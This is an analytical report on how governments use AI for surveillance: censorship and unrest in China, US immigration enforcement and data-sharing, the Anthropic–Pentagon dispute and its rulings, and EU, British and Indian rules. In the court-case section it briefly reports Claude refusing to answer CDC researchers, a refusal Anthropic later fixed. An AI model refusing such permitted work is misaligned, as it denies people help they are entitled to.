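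The government also censors AI models before their public release. Under a 2025 national standard, developers must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". They must also test each model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000 that covers 31 kinds of risk. Some of the rules concern ordinary harms such as discrimination, but others forbid content that undermines state power or damages the nation's image. When Ryan and colleagues tested Chinese models on 200 politically sensitive images, they found censorship of pictures as well as text. Ryan has since described the government's use of generative AI more harshly, in an interview published by CIVICUS as *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). Censorship by a chatbot can be harder to notice than a deleted post, which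 often leaves some trace, because the chatbot can leave out an event and still give an answer that sounds complete.

Chinese officials use AI both to track public opinion and to censor it. Companies sell them software that follows online discussions, warns of growing anger and drafts reports. The state is now paying for models that can monitor content in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because commercial developers have little reason to serve such small markets. It also wants to use these models on speakers of these languages abroad. Until recently, a shortage of censors who could read Tibetan gave Tibetan speakers some protection, which these models could remove.

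### Social credit

The Chinese government does not give every citizen a single score that rises and falls with their behaviour, though many people outside China believe it does. They are mixing up several separate schemes, most of which use little AI.

The government published a plan for a "social credit system" in 2014. In practice, much of the system consists of records on whether companies pay their taxes, meet safety standards and keep contracts. The best-known penalty for individuals is a ban on buying plane or high-speed train tickets, which applies to people whom courts have blacklisted for failing to obey a judgment, usually by not paying a debt. Some cities have tried points schemes, many of which had little effect on daily life. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started each resident with 1,000 points, then added points for things like volunteering and deducted them for things like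 traffic offences. Sesame Credit, which journalists often mistook for the government's score, is a private, voluntary scheme run by Ant Group, a company linked to Alibaba.

The blacklist can still do serious harm. In 2017 the investigative journalist Liu Hu found he could not buy a plane ticket because a court had blacklisted him after he lost a defamation case. Records can also become more dangerous when officials combine them. A debt of little concern to a bank might seriously harm a suspect if the 206 System counts it against them.

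### Privacy law and public opinion

China also has strict privacy rules for companies. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 generally requires companies to have consent or another legal reason for using people's data. In 2022 regulators fined the taxi-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), partly for collecting too much personal data. Earlier, law professor Guo Bing sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that wanted to scan visitors' faces, and a court ordered the park to delete his data. Under rules that took effect in June 2025, businesses may not make face recognition the only way for people to prove their identity if another method would work.

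These laws give people real protection from shops and apps but very little from the police. The 2021 law also covers state agencies, but they do not have to tell people about data collection if doing so would interfere with their duties. Human Rights Watch points out that the Ministry of Public Security answers only to the party. A Uyghur whose phone the police had searched could not realistically sue them the way Guo sued a wildlife park.

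Surveys suggest that many Chinese people approve of these technologies. In a 2018 online survey of about 2,200 people by the political scientist Genia Kostka, 80 per cent approved of social credit schemes. In a later study by Kostka and two colleagues, 67 per cent of Chinese respondents accepted face recognition, compared with 48 per cent of Americans and 38 per cent of Germans. Some of this support is easy to understand, since cameras can deter thieves and help find missing children, and someone cheated by a business may welcome a public blacklist.

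One limit of these results is that people may be afraid to answer honestly. Researchers can reduce this fear with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half the participants see an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people agree with it. When Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in China, support for the Communist Party was between 50 and 70 per cent, compared with over 90 per cent when they asked directly. Questions about cameras are less sensitive than questions about the party, so people may exaggerate their support for cameras less.

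The other limit is that people may not know how the government uses the technology. In an experiment with 750 Chinese students, Xu, Kostka and Cao found that support for social credit fell when they told students the government could use it for repression. A government that censors news about surveillance can therefore make surveillance more popular. The surveys are also weak evidence of opinion in Xinjiang, where honest answers could be dangerous.

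### Does surveillance prevent unrest?

The best evidence on whether these systems work comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports, and combined this data with nearly 3 million government contracts. They identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies and 28,023 contracts these companies had signed with police and other security agencies.

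They first asked whether local governments buy more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, security agencies' purchases of face recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, and purchases of cameras rose by about 0.4. Purchases were only slightly higher in the quarters before the unrest, so the police seem to have been responding to it.

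Something else, such as a change in the local economy, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather that makes unrest more likely, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, because local officials cannot control the weather. When they counted only the unrest that this kind of weather predicted, the estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. That estimate is less reliable than it looks, because their method divides the data at random, and the median result over 100 divisions was 0.24. But every version indicates that unrest leads to more purchases.

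The researchers also used the weather to test whether police purchases of AI reduced unrest. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, the same weather raised unrest by about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. AI and cameras together cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by banks, schools or hospitals made no clear difference, so the reduction does not seem to come from a prefecture's general tendency to adopt technology.

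This is good evidence that police AI can keep a potential trigger from leading to a protest, but weaker evidence that it reduces unrest overall. In average weather, having more police AI made almost no difference, and having more AI and cameras together was associated with somewhat more unrest, perhaps because the police buy equipment where they expect trouble. The estimated reduction of a quarter is also imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. It has limits, since the 2022 protests spread to many cities despite the cameras.

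Less unrest doesn't mean people are more satisfied. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argued that a dictator who can't identify serious opponents has to keep everyone fairly content, for example by paying for schools and hospitals. Digital surveillance identifies the opponents, so the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance at different times and found that, after adoption, local governments spent more on security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public services.

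His finding suggests that surveillance harms more than a few dissidents. Fear of protest is one of the few things that make an unelected government respond to the public, and this benefits even people who would never protest. If AI reduces that fear, they may lose out without being watched themselves. However, his study covers an earlier generation of technology, and local governments may also have cut services for reasons his method could not fully account for.

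### Does control help Chinese AI companies?

Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts can encourage innovation, whereas economists have usually expected dictatorship to hold it back because inventors fear that the state will seize what they build. The researchers followed companies that won their first security contract from a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these companies produced about ten more pieces of software than otherwise expected, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the extra software was for commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting.

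Any large contract could help a company grow, so Beraja and colleagues also compared security contracts with contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The security contracts led to almost ten more products than the others did. When the researchers adjusted for company size and contract value, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant. They reasonably argue that this adjustment removes part of the real effect, since money is one way a contract helps. But the results don't show how much the companies gained from the police work itself and how much from being paid well.

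Data is another likely reason. Face-recognition systems improve as they learn from more faces, and the police have more pictures of faces than almost any company. A 2018 contract with a city police force in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people. In a separate study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared contracts from police forces with many surveillance cameras to contracts from forces with few, and found that companies with access to more police data went on to produce considerably more commercial software. The companies could use the data, or the programs they had trained on it, to make products for shops and offices.

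Repression and innovation can therefore support each other. Unrest leads the police to buy AI, the purchases help companies to improve it, and better AI makes the next protest less likely. The evidence supports each step, but it doesn't show how strong the whole cycle is. The number of software products is also a poor measure of their quality, and Beraja and colleagues accept that most were small improvements. They don't claim that China's success in AI comes mainly from repression. Companies such as DeepSeek became prominent without being known for police work.

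### Exports and American suppliers

Chinese companies have sold surveillance technology to many other governments. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,636 deals from 36 countries to 136 between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 deals and the United States in 215. China also sold the most "smart city" systems, with 158 deals compared with Germany's 124.

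The two countries have different customers. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country.

| Seller | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Strong democracies buy more of this technology in total, partly because they are richer. But autocracies and weak democracies buy more of it than their purchases of other advanced technology would suggest, and they particularly favour Chinese suppliers. Unlike strong democracies, they also buy more of it from China in years of political unrest.

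Those purchases tend to come when democratic institutions are already weakening. Beraja and colleagues suggest that China may be exporting its surveillance state. Their results fit that description, but a government that is becoming more repressive may buy cameras, arrest journalists and rig elections at the same time, without the cameras causing the rest. In strong democracies, Chinese surveillance AI was not associated with a decline in electoral institutions. The buyer's laws and politics therefore seem to matter at least as much as where the equipment comes from.

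Companies don't announce every deal, and American companies may be less willing than Chinese ones to advertise a sale to a dictatorship. But the main results were very similar when Beraja and colleagues left the United States out of the comparison. Their count also doesn't include the size of a deal or whether the system still works. Some cities have bought expensive cameras that nobody maintains.

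American companies also helped build China's surveillance system. Human Rights Watch reported that Thermo Fisher, an American maker of scientific equipment, had supplied DNA sequencers to Xinjiang's police while the police were collecting samples from the population. The company said in 2019 that it would stop such sales in the region. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that IBM, Dell and other American technology companies had sold equipment and software to Chinese police over many years, including software that helped police find connections between people. The companies generally said they had followed the law.

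In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to several Chinese surveillance companies, including iFlytek and the camera maker Hikvision, citing repression in Xinjiang. By then many of them had strong products of their own. The restrictions may have slowed them down, but blocking new chip sales could not recover the technology and knowledge that American companies had sold ten years earlier.

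### From cameras to frontier models

Most of this evidence concerns face recognition before 2021, a much narrower technology than today's frontier models. It shows that a government under pressure will buy AI for social control and that the purchases can work. Its lessons about innovation are harder to apply to frontier models, because language models learn mainly from text and computer code, and police camera footage adds little. Chinese developers of frontier models are also held back more by a lack of chips than by a lack of police data. The contracts could still help companies that work in both fields, such as Baidu and iFlytek.

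Language models could matter more for social control than face recognition does, because they can analyze what people write. If a billion people each wrote 1,000 words of messages a day, reading everything would take more than 8 million people working full time at a normal reading speed. A language model could process the same messages, about 1.5 trillion tokens, for about $105,000 a day, or $38 million a year, at the price of $0.07 per million tokens that Abiri reported for October 2024. A model that cheap would make many mistakes, and collecting the messages would cost more than processing them, but the number of censors would no longer limit how many messages the government could check.

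Officials would still have to act on the results. If the model flagged one message in 10,000 and a billion people each sent 50 a day, officials would receive 5 million warnings daily. Xinjiang's platform needed enormous numbers of officials to follow up its warnings, and one of them complained of colleagues' tired, red eyes. A more capable model might do part of this work by checking a warning against other records or questioning the person in an online chat. The government would then depend less on officials, who sometimes warn their neighbours or refuse to carry out orders.

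No study comparable to *AI-tocracy* has yet measured whether language models reduce unrest. Most Chinese police forces that have announced such systems did so only in 2025, and they have said much more about what the models can do than about what has changed since. People also adapt to being watched. Human Rights Watch found that many of the former Xinjiang residents it interviewed avoided saying anything substantial when they communicated. If people stop writing down what they think, a government will learn little about their views by having a model read every message, though their silence may be enough for a government that mainly wants to prevent them from organising.

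## How do democracies use AI on their own people?

Police in democracies use many of the same kinds of tools as Chinese police, including face recognition, linked databases and software that reads social media. The people they watch have more ways to object, such as suing the police, talking to a newspaper or voting the government out, though how well these work varies a great deal. The United States offers the most detailed evidence, partly because its courts often make officials explain themselves in public.

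### Immigration enforcement in the United States

President Trump won the 2024 election partly on a promise of mass deportations. In July 2025 Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, about $75 billion over four years. A few months earlier, ICE had given the data company Palantir a contract of about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport, follow cases and see who has left the country. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, which shows possible targets on a map and scores how likely each person is to live at a given address.

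ICE officers also carry a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify. An officer photographs someone in the street, and the app searches government photo collections for a match. According to a government document on the app, people cannot refuse, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens. Illinois and Chicago, which sued over the app in January 2026, said officers had used it more than 100,000 times. In Oregon, it gave two names for the same woman. Congressman Bennie Thompson said ICE had told lawmakers that officers could treat a match as definitive and ignore a birth certificate. If so, a citizen the app misidentified would have little chance of correcting the mistake on the spot.

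In September 2025 ICE paid $3.75 million for access to Clearview AI, which has collected billions of photos of faces from the internet. The agency said it needed the access to investigate child abuse and assaults on officers. It also paid Zignal Labs $5.7 million for social media software, which the company says can analyse 8 billion posts a day.

The government has also investigated people for their political views, even when they were in the country legally. At a trial in 2025, an ICE official testified that analysts had written reports on student protesters, taking most of the names from a pro-Israel website that listed about 5,000 people. Judge William Young ruled that September that officials had violated the First Amendment by trying to deport noncitizens over pro-Palestinian views. Officials did much of the investigating by hand. Software like Zignal's could do the first stage of such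 investigations for every foreign student in the country.

### Joined databases and bought data

American agencies used to keep most of their records on people separate, partly because Congress required it. President Nixon had tried to use tax records against his enemies, and in 1976 Congress made those records much harder for other agencies to get. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share their unclassified data with each other to find waste and fraud. Linked records can show, for example, that someone is claiming the same benefit in two states, but they can also help the government find people for other reasons.

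ICE asked the tax agency for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled that this broke a 1976 law, which requires an agency to supply a taxpayer's address with its request. ICE had often given no address or only part of one, and the judge later counted about 42,695 violations. In a separate case, an appeals court declined to block the data-sharing agreement itself. Another judge stopped ICE from using records from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, then allowed it to receive basic details such as addresses. The Supreme Court let Trump's cost-cutting office, DOGE, see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. Government lawyers later admitted that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security agency had not approved.

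Agencies also buy data. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But several agencies have taken the view that they don't need a warrant to buy similar information from data brokers, who get it from phone apps. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that its analysts had searched purchased location data on Americans five times in two and a half years. In 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, confirmed that it bought records of internet traffic, including some from inside the United States.

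Five searches is a small number, but AI could make such searches much easier and combine their results with everything else the government knows. Both agencies belong to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In 2026 the department and Anthropic fell out over whether the department could use Claude for this kind of work.

### The terms Anthropic refused

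American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human. For a long time the Pentagon accepted these limits. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon kept to the limits, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

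In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can turn these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly on practical grounds. He thought they might one day be vital to defence, but that today's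 AI was too unreliable to control them.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations it could carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to do that in an emergency. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier of vital technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

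Parnell was ruling out illegal surveillance, while Amodei was worried about legal surveillance, such as the analysis of bought data. A promise to obey the law does not address that worry. The Pentagon still had a point about who should decide, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But Anthropic was not trying to stop the Pentagon from using another company's model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

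### How the government responded

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

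Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and other agencies began to stop using Claude. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

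The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic told customers that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. But over a hundred corporate customers had already contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

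Officials' behaviour did not fit well with a fear of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the NSA reportedly began using it.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of the deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the contract, which allowed "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger wording on 2 March. It bars the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance, including through bought personal data, and bars the NSA from using them without a new agreement.

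As written, this is close to what Anthropic wanted. OpenAI can also enforce it better, because it runs the models in the cloud with its own filters and has security-cleared staff who work with the government. But the ban covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, and American agencies have long collected Americans' messages as a by-product of spying on foreigners. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) said that existing intelligence rules already allow some forms of domestic surveillance, and that the government could change the policies the contract cites. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to current laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. The Intercept (2026) also found OpenAI's public explanations muddled. OpenAI has released only extracts of the contract, so outsiders cannot check how these terms fit with the rest.

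Google's terms seem weaker. According to a report in The Information that Reuters could not verify, the contract says that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight. It also reportedly requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, and gives the company no right to veto lawful decisions. More than 600 employees had urged Google not to accept classified work. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that Google remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight. Anthropic, by contrast, held that Claude should not be used for domestic mass surveillance at all.

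*The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists eight companies that had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not leave the Pentagon without AI for long. The refusal may still have had some effect, since OpenAI strengthened its terms while the dispute was in the news.

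### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists Anthropic's supporters, including 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier if it followed the law. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a chance to respond first. In a four-page memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the risk had grown because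 the company was becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. But the government no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon is running it.

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation during an active military conflict. In its order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal, not its public statements. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

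| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent needed? | Yes | No |
| Main reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Permanently blocked | In force |

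Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic had no hostile motive, but thought it was enough that the way it trained Claude could limit what the Pentagon could do. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that they relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on a claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent.

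The evidence for this risk looks weak compared with the facts in the California case. The researchers worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The appeals judges deferred to a minister on national security, so they asked only whether his decision was reasonable.

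Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but the government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott remain blocked.

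Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans. Lin's ruling protects a company's right to criticise such surveillance, which may help the public find out about it, but the ruling does not protect anyone from being surveilled.

### The European Union's bans

The European Union has written some of these limits into law. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a part of life unrelated to the behavior being scored. For example, an official could not deny someone housing because software gave them a low score for their friendships. The article also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, as Clearview did, or from security cameras. Police may not use software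 to predict that someone will commit a crime based only on their personality or a profile of them.

Police also may not use live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

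These rules have large gaps. The act treats searches of recorded footage as high-risk, which means police can do them under certain conditions, so they could film a demonstration and identify people afterwards. The act also doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. A spy agency could use live face recognition that the act would forbid police to use, though other privacy laws and the courts might still restrict it.

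Hungary showed how hard the ban can be to enforce. In March 2025 its parliament let the government ban Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march was a minor offence, not one of the serious crimes listed in the act. The European Commission did not stop the law before the Budapest march that June. More than 100,000 people marched anyway, and the police later said they would not punish them.

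Penalties can also be hard to enforce against a foreign company. Data-protection authorities in Italy, France and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million. The company has no office in the EU and has denied that these authorities have jurisdiction over it.

### Live face recognition in Britain

Police in Britain, which is no longer in the EU, regularly use live face recognition. They park a van in a busy street, and its cameras compare passers-by with a watch list, usually of people wanted by the police or the courts. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.1 million faces this way and made 962 arrests. The force reported ten false alerts, or about one for every 315,000 faces. An officer is supposed to check each match before acting on it, and the system deletes the data of people who do not match.

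These figures make a reasonable case for using the technology to find wanted people, though the police scanned about 3,300 faces for each arrest. Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. Ten alerts are too few to prove bias, but tests of another system, which police use to search for faces in recorded images, found a clear bias. At one setting, that system wrongly matched 5.5 per cent of black people and 0.04 per cent of white people.

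The UK Parliament has never passed a law on live face recognition. Police have relied on their general powers, together with privacy and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force rewrote its rules and started again, so the ruling made the police more careful but did not reduce their use of the technology for long. The government began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025, and the next month it announced plans to increase the number of face recognition vans from 10 to 50.

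### India

India's courts recognise strong privacy rights, but its police forces have adopted face recognition without a law that sets out when they may use it. In 2017 nine Supreme Court judges unanimously held that privacy is a fundamental right, and that the state may restrict it only through a law and only in proportion to a legitimate aim. After deadly riots in Delhi in 2020, Home Minister Amit Shah told parliament that software had identified more than 1,100 people by comparing footage with images such as driving-licence and voter-card photos. Delhi's police later told the Internet Freedom Foundation, a campaign group, that they treated a similarity of 80 per cent as a match. In a city of more than 20 million, several people could look that much like a suspect.

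India passed a data protection law in 2023, but it lets the government exempt any state agency for reasons such as security or public order. India has competitive elections, and voters regularly remove state governments. Even so, its privacy law as written has the same main weakness on police surveillance as China's, because it restricts companies much more than the state.

### When restraints work

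Some of the clearest evidence on legal restraints comes from the FBI. Under a law called Section 702, the NSA collects foreigners' messages without a warrant, including their messages to Americans, and the FBI can search those messages. A secret court found that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches in 2020 and early 2021, some about protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. After the FBI changed its software and required approval for large searches, searches for Americans fell from almost 3 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022 and 5,500 in 2024. These are the government's own counts, and one cyber investigation accounted for well over half of the 2021 figure, but that doesn't explain the whole fall. Searches improved because auditors could see every one and a court read their reports.

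Ordinary courts can also stop a programme, if people can show that it affects them. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down SyRI, a system that linked government records to predict who might commit welfare fraud, because it was too secretive and intruded too far on privacy. But a programme's secrecy can also keep it from being reviewed, because people may be unable to prove that it affects them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court turned away a similar challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four because the journalists and lawyers who sued could not prove that the government had collected their messages.

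Legislatures can cut off money for a practice or forbid it. In 2003, Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search for terrorists in a vast collection of personal records, though parts of the project reportedly continued at the NSA. In 2024, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to forbid agencies from buying certain personal data without a warrant, but the bill never passed the Senate. If it had become law, it would have narrowed the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

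Journalists have often been the first to tell the public about surveillance. In the Netherlands, reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws showed how the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The authority had relied partly on an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned in January 2021, long after many families had fallen into debt. The press can also withhold what it learns. The New York Times discovered that the NSA was monitoring Americans' international calls without warrants, but held the story for more than a year at the White House's request. It published the story in December 2005, a year after President Bush's re-election.

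Elections are an imprecise check on government spying, because voters choose a government for many reasons. Poland and Hungary both used Pegasus, Israeli spyware that can read everything on a phone, against critics of their governments. Polish voters removed their government in 2023, and the new one revealed that the authorities had targeted 578 people. In Hungary, the governing party won two thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2022, nine months after journalists exposed the spying.

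Company refusals work best when the customer has no other supplier. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. That ended Microsoft's part in the programme, but the unit had reportedly already moved the data elsewhere. Google achieved less by withdrawing from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. It let the contract lapse after about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project in 2018. Palantir took over the work, and Tom's Hardware reports that Maven has since grown into a $13 billion programme.

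## How do domestic uses change the comparison?

Some people who would normally oppose an arms race make an exception for AI because of how China's government treats its own people. China already uses AI to monitor its population, and they fear that if it dominated the world, it would extend that control to other countries or make it permanent. In the break-even test, this fear lowers R, the value of a world in which the rival leads, and so makes it worth accepting more danger to stay ahead.

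Amodei made the best-known version of this argument in January 2026. In extracts in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he calls China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, describes its government as autocratic, and writes that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". The worst outcome he considers is a global totalitarian dictatorship.

The argument assumes that a government's conduct at home is a good guide to its conduct abroad, that a lead in AI would give it the means to control others, and that this control would be very hard to undo. The last assumption matters because a decade of such control would be a much smaller loss than control that lasted indefinitely.

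### Does repression at home predict aggression abroad?

Several studies have found that states that mistreat their own people are more likely to come into conflict with other states. Caprioli and Trumbore (2006), in *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001*, built an index from ethnic discrimination, gender discrimination and abuses such as torture. The worst states on the index were more likely than others to be in military disputes with other countries, including violent ones. These states did not necessarily start the disputes, but *Repression and international conflict*, using worldwide data on torture, killings, disappearances and arbitrary arrests, finds that repressive states were more likely to start a conflict the following year, even after allowing for their type of government, civil wars and military strength. *Rogue states and territorial disputes* (2014) reports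 support for a similar pattern in claims to other countries' land. Burke-White (2020) also sees a link between repression and aggression after the Cold War, and thinks it gives the United States a security reason to care about abuses in places such as Tibet.

The link may partly run from conflict to repression. *Repression and international conflict* suggests that leaders sometimes repress people at home to prepare for a conflict they already expect. If so, a government that felt threatened by an AI race might respond by becoming more repressive.

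Similarity between states may also affect whether they fight. Duck of Minerva's *The Constructivist Peace* discusses research by Peterson and Graham, which suggests that states that respect human rights are more peaceful with each other, but that states that abuse them also tend to be at peace with each other. On this evidence, a government's human rights record predicts whom it will fight better than it predicts how often it will fight.

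The evidence on democracies has the same limit. According to *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a review by Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab, democracies rarely if ever go to war with each other. Imai and Lo calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to account for this. But Maoz and Abdolali found that from 1816 to 1976 democracies were no less likely than other states to start or join disputes, and that they started conflicts with non-democracies. Canada, a democracy, therefore has more reason to feel safe under American leadership than Vietnam, which is not one.

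These results are averages, which are a weak guide to two unusually powerful countries. China last fought a major war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. The United States has invaded Afghanistan and Iraq since 2001. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei, argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic, and that Americans should ask whether China is aggressive rather than whether it is autocratic.

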